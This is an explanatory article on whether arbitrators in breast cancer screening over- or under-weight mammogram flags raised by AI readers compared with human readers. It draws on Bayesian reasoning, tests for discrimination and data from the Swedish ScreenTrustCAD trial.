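# Arbitrator bias for or against flags known to come from AI

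## How disagreements between a human reader and an AI reader are settled

In medical screening, arbitration is the step where a third reader, a pair of readers or a panel makes the final decision on a case that two readers judged differently. In many countries' breast screening programmes, two people, usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and an arbitrator settles their disagreements. Researchers and health services are now testing AI systems as one of the readers. The arbitrator then has one opinion from a colleague and one from an AI system, and usually knows which is which. The arbitrator may give the AI's opinion less weight than its reliability warrants (discounting), more (deference), or about the right amount.

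This imaginary case follows the procedure in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a study with 22 readers from two London centres. A radiologist reads a 58-year-old woman's routine mammogram and passes it as normal. An AI system, used in place of a second radiologist, flags the case as suspicious by drawing a box around a small area in the left breast. The case is now discordant, meaning that the two readings disagree, and two other readers settle it together. They look at the new images and the ones from three years ago, and only then at the first reader's paperwork and the AI's box. They see little change since the last screening and overrule the flag. The woman receives a normal result and will get her next invitation in three years.

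By dismissing the AI's box, the pair either spared the woman a worrying and needless visit, if the tissue was harmless, or missed an early cancer that will become apparent later. If they would have decided differently had a colleague drawn the same box in the same place, the difference is a label effect, which is a change in the decision caused only by knowing the source, with the case and the opinion held fixed.

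### Double reading and how programmes measure it

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes double reading with arbitration as standard practice in more than 27 European countries and in others including Japan and Australia. A second reader finds cancers that the first missed but also adds false alarms. If a programme recalled (called back for further tests) every woman whom either reader flagged, it would recall many more healthy women. The ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, gives this as the reason for sending cases where the readers disagree to a third reader or to a discussion between the first two.

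Three ratios describe how well the whole arrangement works. Write TP for the women with cancer whom the programme recalls, FN for the women with cancer whom it does not, FP for the healthy women it recalls and TN for the healthy women it leaves alone. Then:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of cancers that lead to a recall;
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy women whom the programme leaves alone;
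- positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

The part of the London study that used two human readers included 723 women with cancer and 44,879 without. After arbitration, the sensitivity was 48.0%, the specificity 96.5% and the PPV 18.0%. Because cancer is so rare in screening, even a specificity of 96.5% meant that roughly 1,570 women without cancer were recalled, compared with fewer than 350 women with cancer.

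The sensitivity of 48% depends heavily on which cancers one counts. Warren and colleagues followed every woman for 39 months, so their total includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose from symptoms after a normal screen and before the next one, and next-round cancers, which are found at the following screening visit. For cancers found at the original screening, sensitivity was 92.6%. The later cancers matter for judging arbitration because a woman whom the arbitrator does not recall has no further tests, and only later follow-up can show that an overruled flag was right. The wait differs between countries because England screens every three years and Norway every two.

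### Who arbitrates, and which cases reach them

Arbitration rules vary even within one national programme. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data from a trial at 46 English centres, all of which arbitrated disagreements. A single third reader decided at 13 centres, and a group of two or more decided at the other 33. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, to lower the recall rate.

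The arbitrator's workload depends on whether a service arbitrates only discordant cases or every flagged case. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared five services in the National Health Service (NHS). The three that arbitrated only discordant cases sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of women to arbitration, while the two that arbitrated every flagged case sent 5.6% and 12.1%. The choice also affects which flags arbitrators see. When only discordant cases go to arbitration, women flagged by both readers go straight to the assessment clinic. If one reader is an AI system, the arbitrator therefore sees only the AI flags that a colleague rejected.

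In Norway, by contrast, the two radiologists who read the case discuss it themselves and call in a third only if they cannot agree (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*). The reader who raised the flag can therefore point to the spot and argue for it, which an AI system in place of that reader could not do.

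Centres also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. The English screening software has a blinding option that replaces that opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader could still find it in the paper notes, but will rarely look when working at speed. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader had flagged a case, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader had passed the case, their modelling showed practically no difference. PPV was slightly higher with blinding (22.1% against 20.6%), but centres that blind may differ in other ways, since their first readers, whom blinding cannot affect, also flagged fewer women.

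Even among human readers, the influence of an opinion seems to depend on whose it is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a retrospective study, found that the first reader's opinion influenced the second reader's, and that the degree of influence depended on their relative experience.

### How often arbitrators overrule human flags

Arbitrators overrule many flags even when both readers are human. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader flagged 4.76% of them (38,295 women). Adding the women whom only the second reader flagged brought the total to 6.19% (49,857). After arbitration the centres recalled 4.08% (32,863), fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled. About a third of the women whom at least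 one reader had flagged (16,994) were not recalled. The second reader alone flagged only 11,562 women, so the first reader had flagged at least 5,432 of the women whose flags were overruled.

These totals mix lone flags with flags that both readers raised, so they understate how often lone flags are dismissed. The Norwegian data separate the two. Among 487,118 women, the consensus discussion dismissed 27,008 of 35,818 discordant cases (75%), but only 23% of cases that both radiologists had flagged. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 to 5, and a 2, "probably benign", is enough to send a case to discussion. Such a low threshold should lead to many dismissals, but the rate was similar in Coventry, where a third reader settled disagreements. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that only 27% of 5,635 arbitrations there went on to assessment.

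Most of this overruling is sensible. Among the flags that Norwegian radiologists upheld, 8% of those raised by only one reader led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of those raised by both. Dismissing every flag raised by only one reader would still be a mistake, because in England the second reader alone detected 627 of the 7,055 cancers (nearly 9%), although these tended to be smaller and of lower grade.

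Arbitration between human readers also misses real cancers. Martiniussen and colleagues found that 117 of 911 interval cancers (12.8%) occurred in women whose cases had been dismissed at a consensus discussion. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women dismissed at consensus as for women whom both radiologists had passed. In the human-only part of the London study, at least one reader had flagged about 21 of the 136 women who later had interval cancers, and about 8 of those flags remained after arbitration. Any finding that arbitrators overruled correct AI flags needs to be compared with losses like these.

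Arbitration can also overrule one reader much more often than the other when both are human. In a small London audit by Ramanujam, Pervez and colleagues (2025), arbitration overruled 48 of the 59 recalls that the first reader had requested (81%), yet it recalled 50 of 105 women whom the first reader had passed. Perhaps second readers who had seen the first opinion disagreed only when they felt sure, but the audit's figures are not enough to tell.

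### AI in place of the second reader

An AI system can enter this process at two points. In the first arrangement, it replaces the second human reader, as in the example of the London woman. The first radiologist reads as before, the AI system reads independently, and the centre's usual rule decides which cases go to arbitration. Mammograms that the system cannot process, such as those of women with breast implants, still need two human readers. In the London study, the system could not process 8.7% of cases.

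Replacing the second reader with an AI system saves reading time but creates more disagreements. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only discordant cases, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrated every flagged case. This is partly because the AI system and the first reader together flagged more healthy women than two human readers had. Another reason is probably that the AI system read the images independently, whereas second readers at both centres could see the first reader's opinion and may have been swayed by it. The arbitrators' treatment of the AI's opinion therefore decides the outcome for many more women than before.

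The information shown to the arbitrator depends on the product. The Google system in the London study scores each suspicious area and uses the highest score for the case. It flags the case if that score exceeds a threshold chosen for the centre. The arbitrators saw a copy of the mammogram with a box around each area above the threshold, but no scores, so a box just above the threshold looked the same as one far above it. The system that Sharma and colleagues evaluated, Mia from the British company Kheiron, suggested only "recall" or "no recall" for the case.

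A human reader's flag usually comes with more explanation than an AI reader's. Arbitrators in the NHS can look up both readers' decisions in the screening software and consult the clinical paperwork, where a human reader may have written an opinion, drawn the suspicious area on a diagram, or both. For a quarter of the women at one London centre, though, the study's paperwork gave the human opinion but no location. The screening software also requires an "assessment reason" for each recall, which Kelly and colleagues note the AI system did not supply.

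The form of each opinion reveals its source, because the AI's appears as boxes laid over the image and the human's appears on paper. The paperwork for an AI-read case also holds one human opinion instead of the usual two, so an arbitrator could infer the source from the missing opinion alone. Warren and colleagues concluded that they could not hide the source from their readers, and added that readers in a working clinic would see it too. Better software would remove some of these clues, but eight of the nine services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still used paper to direct the work.

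The arbitrator knows that a machine raised an AI flag, and the flag comes with less explanation than a human reader's. If two arbitrators overrule the AI's box on the London woman's mammogram, they might distrust the machine, or they might have wanted a sentence saying what was wrong with the tissue.

### AI as an additional reader

In the second arrangement, two humans read every mammogram as usual, and the AI system reads after them. If the AI system flags a case that both humans passed, an arbitrator reviews it. The British GEMINI study used this kind of workflow.

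The source is even harder to conceal here. When both human readers have called a case normal and it still goes to arbitration, the arbitrator can work out that the AI system must have sent it, even if the boxes are removed or redrawn in another style.

The arbitrator also has more reason to doubt an AI flag when the AI is an additional reader, because two trained people have already looked at the images and seen nothing worth a recall. A cautious arbitrator could reasonably overrule a larger share of AI flags in this workflow than in the replacement workflow without being biased against AI. Overruling a correct flag also has different consequences in the two workflows. When the AI is an additional reader, the woman is no worse off than she would have been under ordinary double reading. In the replacement workflow she may be worse off, because the AI replaced a person who might have flagged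 the same cancer and whose flag might have survived arbitration.

Researchers can hide the source of each opinion in an experiment if they control how every opinion looks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed human and AI marks as identical boxes and revealed their source to the next reader in only half of the cases.

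## How to tell bias from justified discounting

Suppose a screening centre's arbitrators overrule 90% of the flags raised only by an AI system and 70% of those raised only by a human reader. The arbitrators may distrust machines, or they may rightly overrule more of the AI system's lone flags because they know these turn out to be cancer less often. Either explanation fits the overrule rates, so telling bias from justified discounting requires knowing how reliable each source is.

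### How an unbiased arbitrator would weigh the opinions

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, determines how much weight an opinion deserves. Written in odds (a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99), it is:

posterior odds of cancer = prior odds × LR(opinions) × LR(look)

LR stands for likelihood ratio, and the three terms are:

- the prior odds, which are the odds for any woman who comes to screening (about 1 to 62 in the human-only part of the London study, counting cancers found over 39 months);
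- LR(opinions) = P(this pattern of opinions | cancer) / P(this pattern of opinions | no cancer);
- LR(look) = P(what the arbitrator sees | cancer) / P(what the arbitrator sees | no cancer).

A lone AI flag means that the AI flagged the case and a colleague passed it, so the colleague's pass counts as evidence too. If this combination has a lower likelihood ratio than a lone human flag, the odds of cancer are lower after the AI flag, even when the arbitrator sees the same thing in the same tissue. An arbitrator who treated the two flags alike would then be mistaken.

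Multiplying the terms is correct only if the arbitrator's look at the image is independent of the opinions, both among women with cancer and among women without it. Usually it is not, because everyone studies the same image. A tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for the reader, the AI system and the arbitrator to find, and a scar can mislead all three. The dependence is stronger if the arbitrator sees the AI's box first, because the box directs the look. When the look and the opinions are dependent, the last term has to be P(look | cancer, opinions) / P(look | no cancer, opinions), which measures only what the look adds to the opinions.

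People who skip this correction count shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each draw on part of a common pool of evidence. The more of the AI's evidence the person already has, the less its advice adds, and someone who treats that evidence as independent of their own can make worse decisions with the advice than without it. The weight an opinion deserves at arbitration therefore depends on more than its accuracy. Human readers and arbitrators have similar training and probably miss similar things, so an AI flag may add more to an arbitrator's own reading than a flag from an equally accurate colleague would.

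Radiologists seem to double-count evidence they share with an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, then estimated how far the predictions moved them. On a log scale the terms of Bayes' rule add up, and a correct reader gives each a weight of 1. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26, and treated the two as independent. Although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and made it worse where the AI was uncertain. Double-counting can explain that harm, but underweighting alone cannot, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct answer. However, these radiologists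 were combining the AI's view only with their own, and an arbitrator also has a colleague's opinion to consider.

The arbitrator also needs a cut-off. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a decision-maker acts when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a cancer is 32 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the arbitrator should recall when the odds of cancer are above 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%. An unbiased arbitrator weighs each opinion correctly and uses the same cut-off whichever reader raised the flag.

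### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An arbitrator receives 1,000 lone human flags and 1,000 lone AI flags, looks at the images, and judges the tissue in each case harmless, doubtful or suspicious. The centre wants a recall whenever the probability of cancer is above 3%.

| Arbitrator's own look | Human flags (cancers) | Decision | AI flags (cancers) | Decision |
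|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 700 (1) | Overrule | 700 (1) | Overrule |
| Doubtful | 200 (10) | Recall | 200 (2) | Overrule |
| Suspicious | 100 (20) | Recall | 100 (20) | Recall |

A doubtful area is cancer in 5% of cases if a colleague flagged it and in 1% if the AI did, perhaps because the AI marks many vague shadows that a trained reader would let pass. When an area looks plainly suspicious, the risk of cancer is the same whoever flagged it. The arbitrator knows these risks and recalls every group above 3%, so the arbitrator is unbiased even though they overrule 90% of AI flags and 70% of human flags. Overruling the doubtful AI flags misses 2 cancers and spares 198 healthy women a recall, or 99 women for each cancer missed. The centre would accept only about 32 needless recalls to find one cancer.

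If the doubtful AI flags included 12 cancers instead of 2, the risk in that group would be 6%, slightly higher than among the doubtful human flags, which the arbitrator recalls. If the arbitrator still overruled these AI flags, the overrule rate would remain 90%, but it would now reflect bias. Overruling would spare only about 16 healthy women a recall for each cancer missed.

### The label effect and what it costs

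The label effect isolates the part of a decision that depends on the source label:

label effect = P(recall | case, mark, label "AI") − P(recall | same case, same mark, label "human")

A negative value means the arbitrator recalls less often when the label is "AI". In the example, the label matters only for doubtful cases. If someone relabelled all 1,000 AI flags as a colleague's, the arbitrator would recall 300 women instead of 100, so the average label effect is −0.2.

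The label effect is −0.2 in both versions, but the label does net good in one and net harm in the other. If a missed cancer counts as 32 needless recalls and the doubtful group contains 2 cancers, the label avoids 198 needless recalls and misses 2 cancers, a net benefit equivalent to avoiding 134 needless recalls (198 − 2 × 32). When the group contains 12 cancers, the label avoids 188 needless recalls and misses 12 cancers, a net harm equivalent to 196 needless recalls (12 × 32 − 188). A label effect of zero would not prove that the arbitrator was unbiased either. In the original version, an arbitrator who ignored the source and recalled every doubtful case would show no label effect, but would be deferring to the AI by recalling women whose risk was 1%.

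*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also separates how often people follow an AI system from the losses that result. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. The right level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. The paper rejects the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, because it confuses judging how likely the AI is to be right with deciding whether to follow it on the information available. By the common definition, overruling the 2 doubtful AI flags that turned out to be cancers was an error, even though it was the correct decision given a risk of 1%.

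Guo and colleagues also split the loss from poor decisions into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely, and one from following it in the wrong cases. An arbitrator who recalled 100 doubtful AI flags and overruled the 100 suspicious ones would have the same 90% overrule rate as before but, in the original version of the example, would find about 1 cancer instead of 20.

### Comparing overrule rates by source

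Overrule rates are easy to collect, and they show how many women a difference in treatment could affect. In research on discrimination, comparing such rates is called a benchmark test. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains the test's weakness using bank loans, where a lower approval rate for one group may reflect bias or a real difference in creditworthiness.

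For AI flags, the underlying difference depends partly on the system's settings. Lowering the score needed to flag a case adds weaker flags, and arbitrators would overrule a larger share without changing their standards. A gap between two sources can also arise when both are human, as it did between first and second readers in the audit by Ramanujam and colleagues.

Statistical adjustment can only partly separate bias from justified discounting. An analyst could compare AI and human flags on lesions of the same type and size in equally dense breasts, but the arbitrator also saw things that the database does not record. Adjusting for too much can hide bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods. Because this was how they discriminated, an analysis that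 controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination. Similarly, if only human readers write a description beside their flags, controlling for whether a flag has a description would remove most of the gap between AI and human flags, whatever its cause.

### Comparing PPV among recalled women

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. If a bank holds minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who receive loans should repay more often than other borrowers. Applied to arbitration, this outcome test compares the PPV of recalls that began with a lone AI flag with that of recalls that began with a lone human flag. A higher PPV for the AI-flagged recalls would suggest that arbitrators uphold only the AI's most convincing flags. A Swedish trial published the recall and PPV figures needed for this test.

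In the invented example, the PPV is 20% for AI flags (20 of 100) and 10% for human flags (30 of 300). The outcome test therefore indicates bias against the AI, even in the version where the arbitrator is unbiased.

The test fails there because bias lies in the cut-off, the lowest risk at which the arbitrator recalls a woman. PPV averages over every woman above the cut-off, including those whose cancer was obvious. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this, known as the infra-marginality problem, with police searches. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Officers who search everyone above 10%, whatever their race, will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

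Adding the benchmark test does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with the same search rates and the same rates of finding contraband. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first situation, officers need less suspicion to search red drivers than blue drivers (30% against 35%), so the bias is against red drivers. In the second, they need less suspicion to search blue drivers (25% against 30%), so the bias is against blue drivers.

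Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, worked out when the two tests together can be trusted. If a group receives favourable decisions less often than another, and those decisions turn out better, it faces a stricter cut-off. This holds provided that the group's share of cases only rises or only falls as the estimated probability of a good outcome rises. They found that this condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, policing and law-school admissions. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, and it consistently indicated discrimination against racial minorities, whereas the outcome test alone indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies.

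Arbitrators who recalled fewer women on AI flags and found cancer in a higher share of those recalled would meet both parts of the combined test. But the condition may well fail for AI flags, because it tends to fail when one group is easier to sort than the other. In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Gaebler and Goel give the example of a bank that applies the same 50% cut-off to everyone, yet approves a smaller share of one group (38% against 50%) and has a larger share of those loans repaid (67% against 62%). The invented example has the same structure. Its four levels of risk are 0.14%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and the AI's share of the flags at those levels is half, all, none and half. Real AI flags could behave like this if most of them marked harmless features that an arbitrator dismisses at a glance and the rest marked tumours that are obvious once pointed out.

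A better approach is to find the cases near the cut-off. If cases reach arbitrators more or less at random, and a lenient and a strict arbitrator rank them in the same order, the women whom only the lenient one would recall lie between their two cut-offs. The PPV among those women, calculated separately for AI and human flags, shows whether the cut-offs differ by source.

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, prove that an outcome test can mislead even with perfect knowledge of the marginal cases, if the cut-off also varies with features that the analyst cannot see. For example, an arbitrator might recall at a lower risk when the tissue suggests a fast-growing tumour. Such features can invalidate the test even if they are unrelated to the source of the flag. Canay and colleagues also separate three reasons for a stricter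 cut-off that the data may not distinguish: a dislike of the group, a wrong belief about its risk, and a real difference in the burden of acting on its cases. All three could apply to AI flags. The extra burden might be writing the "assessment reason" that the AI system leaves blank.

The outcome test's other weakness is that it leaves out the women whom the arbitrator did not recall, a problem economists call selective labels. When the number of cancers among the doubtful AI flags changed from 2 to 12, the PPVs stayed at 20% and 10%, because nobody tests women whose flags the arbitrator has overruled.

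Long follow-up can partly show whether an arbitrator was right to overrule an AI flag. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study of women at their first screening, counted interval cancers and cancers found at the next round as well as those found at the first. Experts who reviewed 12 interval cancers without knowing the original result judged that radiologists had missed visible signs in 5 of them, and the AI system had given all 5 its highest risk score. For the other 7, it is less clear that a flag on the original images would have been based on signs of the cancer. Studies that follow up overruled flags therefore need to check whether the AI's box was in the place where the cancer later appeared.

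An expert panel can judge every case without delay. Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five chest radiologists as their standard, partly to avoid selective labels. But a human panel is a questionable judge of flags that human readers tend to reject, since it may reject them too.

### Randomising the label

An experimenter can measure the label effect directly by showing arbitrators the same case with the same mark and a randomly assigned label of "AI" or "human". The two groups of cases then differ on average only in the label, so the analyst doesn't need to make adjustments or assumptions about risk. Sossavi and colleagues used a variant that compares a label with no label by revealing the source in a random half of cases.

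Economists have long used this design to study hiring, by sending employers fictitious applications under randomly assigned names. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) shows how sending several applications to each job can reveal differences between employers. In one such experiment, it estimates that at least 85% of the jobs that contacted both of two white applicants and neither of two black applicants were discriminating illegally. Arbitrators may differ as much. If half of them discount AI flags and half defer to them, the average label effect could be zero even though most decisions near the cut-off depend on which arbitrator gets the case. Each arbitrator therefore needs to judge many cases under both labels. Before repeating a case, researchers need to wait long enough for the arbitrator to forget it, and Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks.

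Randomisation shows that the label changed the decision, but not whether the change was a mistake. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a review of the economics literature, reports a similar limit in hiring experiments, which capture both prejudice and statistical discrimination, the use of group membership as evidence about an individual. Tests on marginal cases capture only the bias. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. In arbitration, that means giving an AI's flag more or less weight than the AI's record justifies.

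To measure how much the label effect harms decisions, the experimenter needs cases with known outcomes and has to measure the effect separately in women with cancer and women without. Mislabelled cases complicate the calculation because an arbitrator who correctly trusts colleagues more will be misled by an AI mark labelled "human", and a bad decision on that case results from the experimenter's false label. The experimenter can therefore judge how well the arbitrator uses the source only from correctly labelled cases.

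Experiments also tend to include far more cancer than a screening clinic sees, because otherwise readers would have to read thousands of examinations to see a few tumours. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the 758 examinations came from women with cancer. Without AI support, radiologists in the study flagged 59% of the examinations, compared with 34% when radiologists had read the same images in ordinary screening. Among the 379 women without cancer, the number flagged rose from 17 to 126. Readers who expect more cancer start from higher prior odds, so different cases fall near the cut-off, where a label can change the decision. A label effect in such a study is good evidence that arbitrators respond to the source, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a clinic.

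## A Swedish trial in which panels recalled fewer women flagged only by AI

The ScreenTrustCAD trial ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. It recorded how arbitrators handled AI flags in ordinary screening, where the hospital found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. The trial did not randomise the labels showing where each flag came from, so it shows how often panels overruled each kind of flag but not why.

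### How the trial worked

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. An AI system, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, also read each examination and gave it an abnormality score. A score above 53.4 counted as a flag. The researchers had set that threshold using older images, aiming for the AI system and one radiologist to find 2% more cancers together than two radiologists would. If any of the three readers flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

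These panels saw more of the AI's output than the London arbitrators did. They had the score for the examination, an outline around each suspicious area and a score for each outline, so they could tell a strong flag from one that barely crossed the threshold. They also had the woman's medical history.

The hospital's 11 breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, did all the reading and made up the panels. Both jobs went to whoever was available. The trial protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), confirms that a panel could include the radiologists who had first read the case.

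The radiologists attended a workshop on the AI's scores and outlines and then learned on the job. The protocol prohibited analyzing the AI's accuracy during the trial because the results might have changed how much the radiologists trusted it. The panels therefore had no running count of how many AI flags had turned out to be cancer, information they needed to weigh each new flag.

In the trial's main comparison, among 55,581 women, flags from the AI or the first radiologist led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for flags from the two radiologists. The AI and one radiologist flagged 21% more women than the two radiologists did, but the panels recalled 4% fewer women. With all three readers, the hospital found 269 cancers, 8% more than with the two radiologists, and recalled 5% more women.

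All these figures come from one set of decisions, which the panels made with all three opinions available. The trial did not run the replacement workflow, in which an arbitrator would see an AI flag that only one human reader had rejected. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI system, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

### Recalls and cancers by who raised the flag

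In March 2025, *Radiology* published a second analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which grouped the flagged cases by the source of the flag. It covered 54,991 women, of whom 5,489 had at least one flag and 1,348 were recalled. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Who flagged the case | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Share recalled | PPV | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
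|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

(The recalls in the five groups add up to 1,353, five more than the published total. Some trade reports also contain small slips, such as 5,480 flagged women or a recall share of 14.8% for lone radiologist flags.)

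The panels overruled 95% of the flags that only the AI raised and 86% of those that only one radiologist raised. Even the lower figure exceeds the rate in the Norwegian consensus discussions, which dismissed 75% of discordant cases. Perhaps the AI's low scores on the cases that only one radiologist flagged made the panels more likely to dismiss them.

Among women flagged only by the AI, the panels found one cancer for every 4 or 5 they recalled. Among those flagged only by one radiologist, they found one for every 29. The rate was lowest among women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI. The panels recalled most of these women, 360 of 629, and found 9 cancers, or one for every 40 recalls.

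The table also shows that panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, with 5 cancers found per 1,000. Of the women flagged by both radiologists, panels recalled 57.2%, with 14 cancers found per 1,000. Of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, panels recalled only 38.6%, yet 97 cancers were found per 1,000. Agreement from the AI was a much stronger sign of cancer than agreement from a second radiologist, but panels recalled a smaller share of women when the agreement came from the AI.

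Cancers that the panels missed are unlikely to reverse this. Agreement between two radiologists would be as strong a sign of cancer as agreement between a radiologist and the AI only if nearly one in five (about 52) of the 269 women whom both radiologists flagged but the panels did not recall had an undetected cancer.

The comparison between lone flags is less reliable because the two groups contain only 28 cancers between them. Lone AI flags led to twice as many cancers per 1,000 as lone radiologist flags, but chance could explain the difference. Some of the AI's advantage also came from in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began and may never do so. Counting only invasive cancers, the PPV was still about four times as high for lone AI flags (13%) as for lone radiologist flags (3.07%), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening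 Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

### What the outcome test indicates

The outcome test, which compares the PPV of recalls from each source, indicates that the panels held flags raised only by AI to a stricter standard. Gaebler and Goel's combined test supports the same conclusion, since the panels recalled these women less often and found cancer in a larger share of those they recalled. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance.

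If the panels had recalled 14.2% of the lone AI flags, the same rate as for lone radiologist flags, they would have recalled about 181 more women by a rough calculation. Finding about 6 cancers among those women would have been enough to match the 3.4% PPV of recalls for lone radiologist flags.

It is unknown whether there were 6 cancers to find. The combined test can fail when one source's flags are easier to sort, as in the invented example, and the AI's flags may have been easier to sort. The panels could look up earlier mammograms and the medical history, and Dembrower and colleagues wrote in 2023 that anyone considering reading by AI alone would first have to make sure this information was taken into account. If earlier images showed that many of the AI's outlines marked old scars or stable lumps, the panels could have dismissed those without using a stricter cut-off. The protocol included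 a plan to review healthy women whom only the AI had flagged, to see how often earlier images or clinical details could have prevented the false alarm.

Radiologists may also have based some flags on information the AI didn't have. A woman who reports a lump may need a recall whatever her mammogram shows, and such cases would raise the share of human flags that panels upheld while lowering the PPV. The 2025 analysis may have removed many of these cases. It covers 590 fewer women than the 2023 paper, and subtracting one set of counts from the other suggests that only radiologists had flagged 353 of the missing women and that panels had recalled about two-thirds of those 353. That pattern would fit women with symptoms, but this is a guess.

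### Explanations other than distrust of the AI

Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a panel looking at a lone AI flag is "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues have already looked and found nothing. This is psychologically plausible and doesn't require any dislike of machines. But a lone radiologist flag also had two passes against it, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI. If the passes explain why panels recalled fewer women flagged only by AI, the panels must have given a colleague's pass more weight than the AI's. The cancer counts give little support for that weighting, because cases that the AI passed rarely turned out to be cancer even when both radiologists had flagged them.

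Another possible explanation is that the AI marked cancers that people cannot see. The 2025 paper, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, said the lower recall share might reflect image signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist". A panel that sees nothing in the outlined tissue might overrule the flag whoever raised it, in which case the AI label would have no effect.

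Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, makes this more plausible. Its researchers used AI to identify high-risk women among those with normal mammogram results, and offered some of them an MRI scan. The scans found almost 64 cancers per 1,000 women, the German radiologist Christiane Kuhl told AuntMinnieEurope. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the high-risk women who had the scan. AI can evidently find information about cancer in images that radiologists have called normal. But ScreenTrustMRI used it to estimate a woman's risk, which is a different task from marking a spot for a panel to judge.

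If the panels could not see the signs that the AI flagged, that would explain the low share of women they recalled. It would not fully justify it, because a reader's track record can justify a recall even when the tissue looks harmless. The panels had no such record for the AI. They also had limited means of following up a flag they could not see, because the hospital examined recalled women with extra mammogram views, tomosynthesis (a layered X-ray of the breast) and ultrasound. Those tests might have missed a cancer visible only on MRI, which would then have been recorded as a false alarm.

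In all 19 cancers that the panels found after a flag from the AI alone, the AI's outline matched the site of the tumour. AuntMinnie describes two of the women. One, aged 55, had an AI score of 73 and a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already reached a lymph node. The other, aged 49, had a score of 54, just over the threshold, and a 6 mm invasive cancer. In each case two radiologists had passed the images and a panel decided on a recall after looking again, so at least some of what the AI flagged was visible enough to act on.

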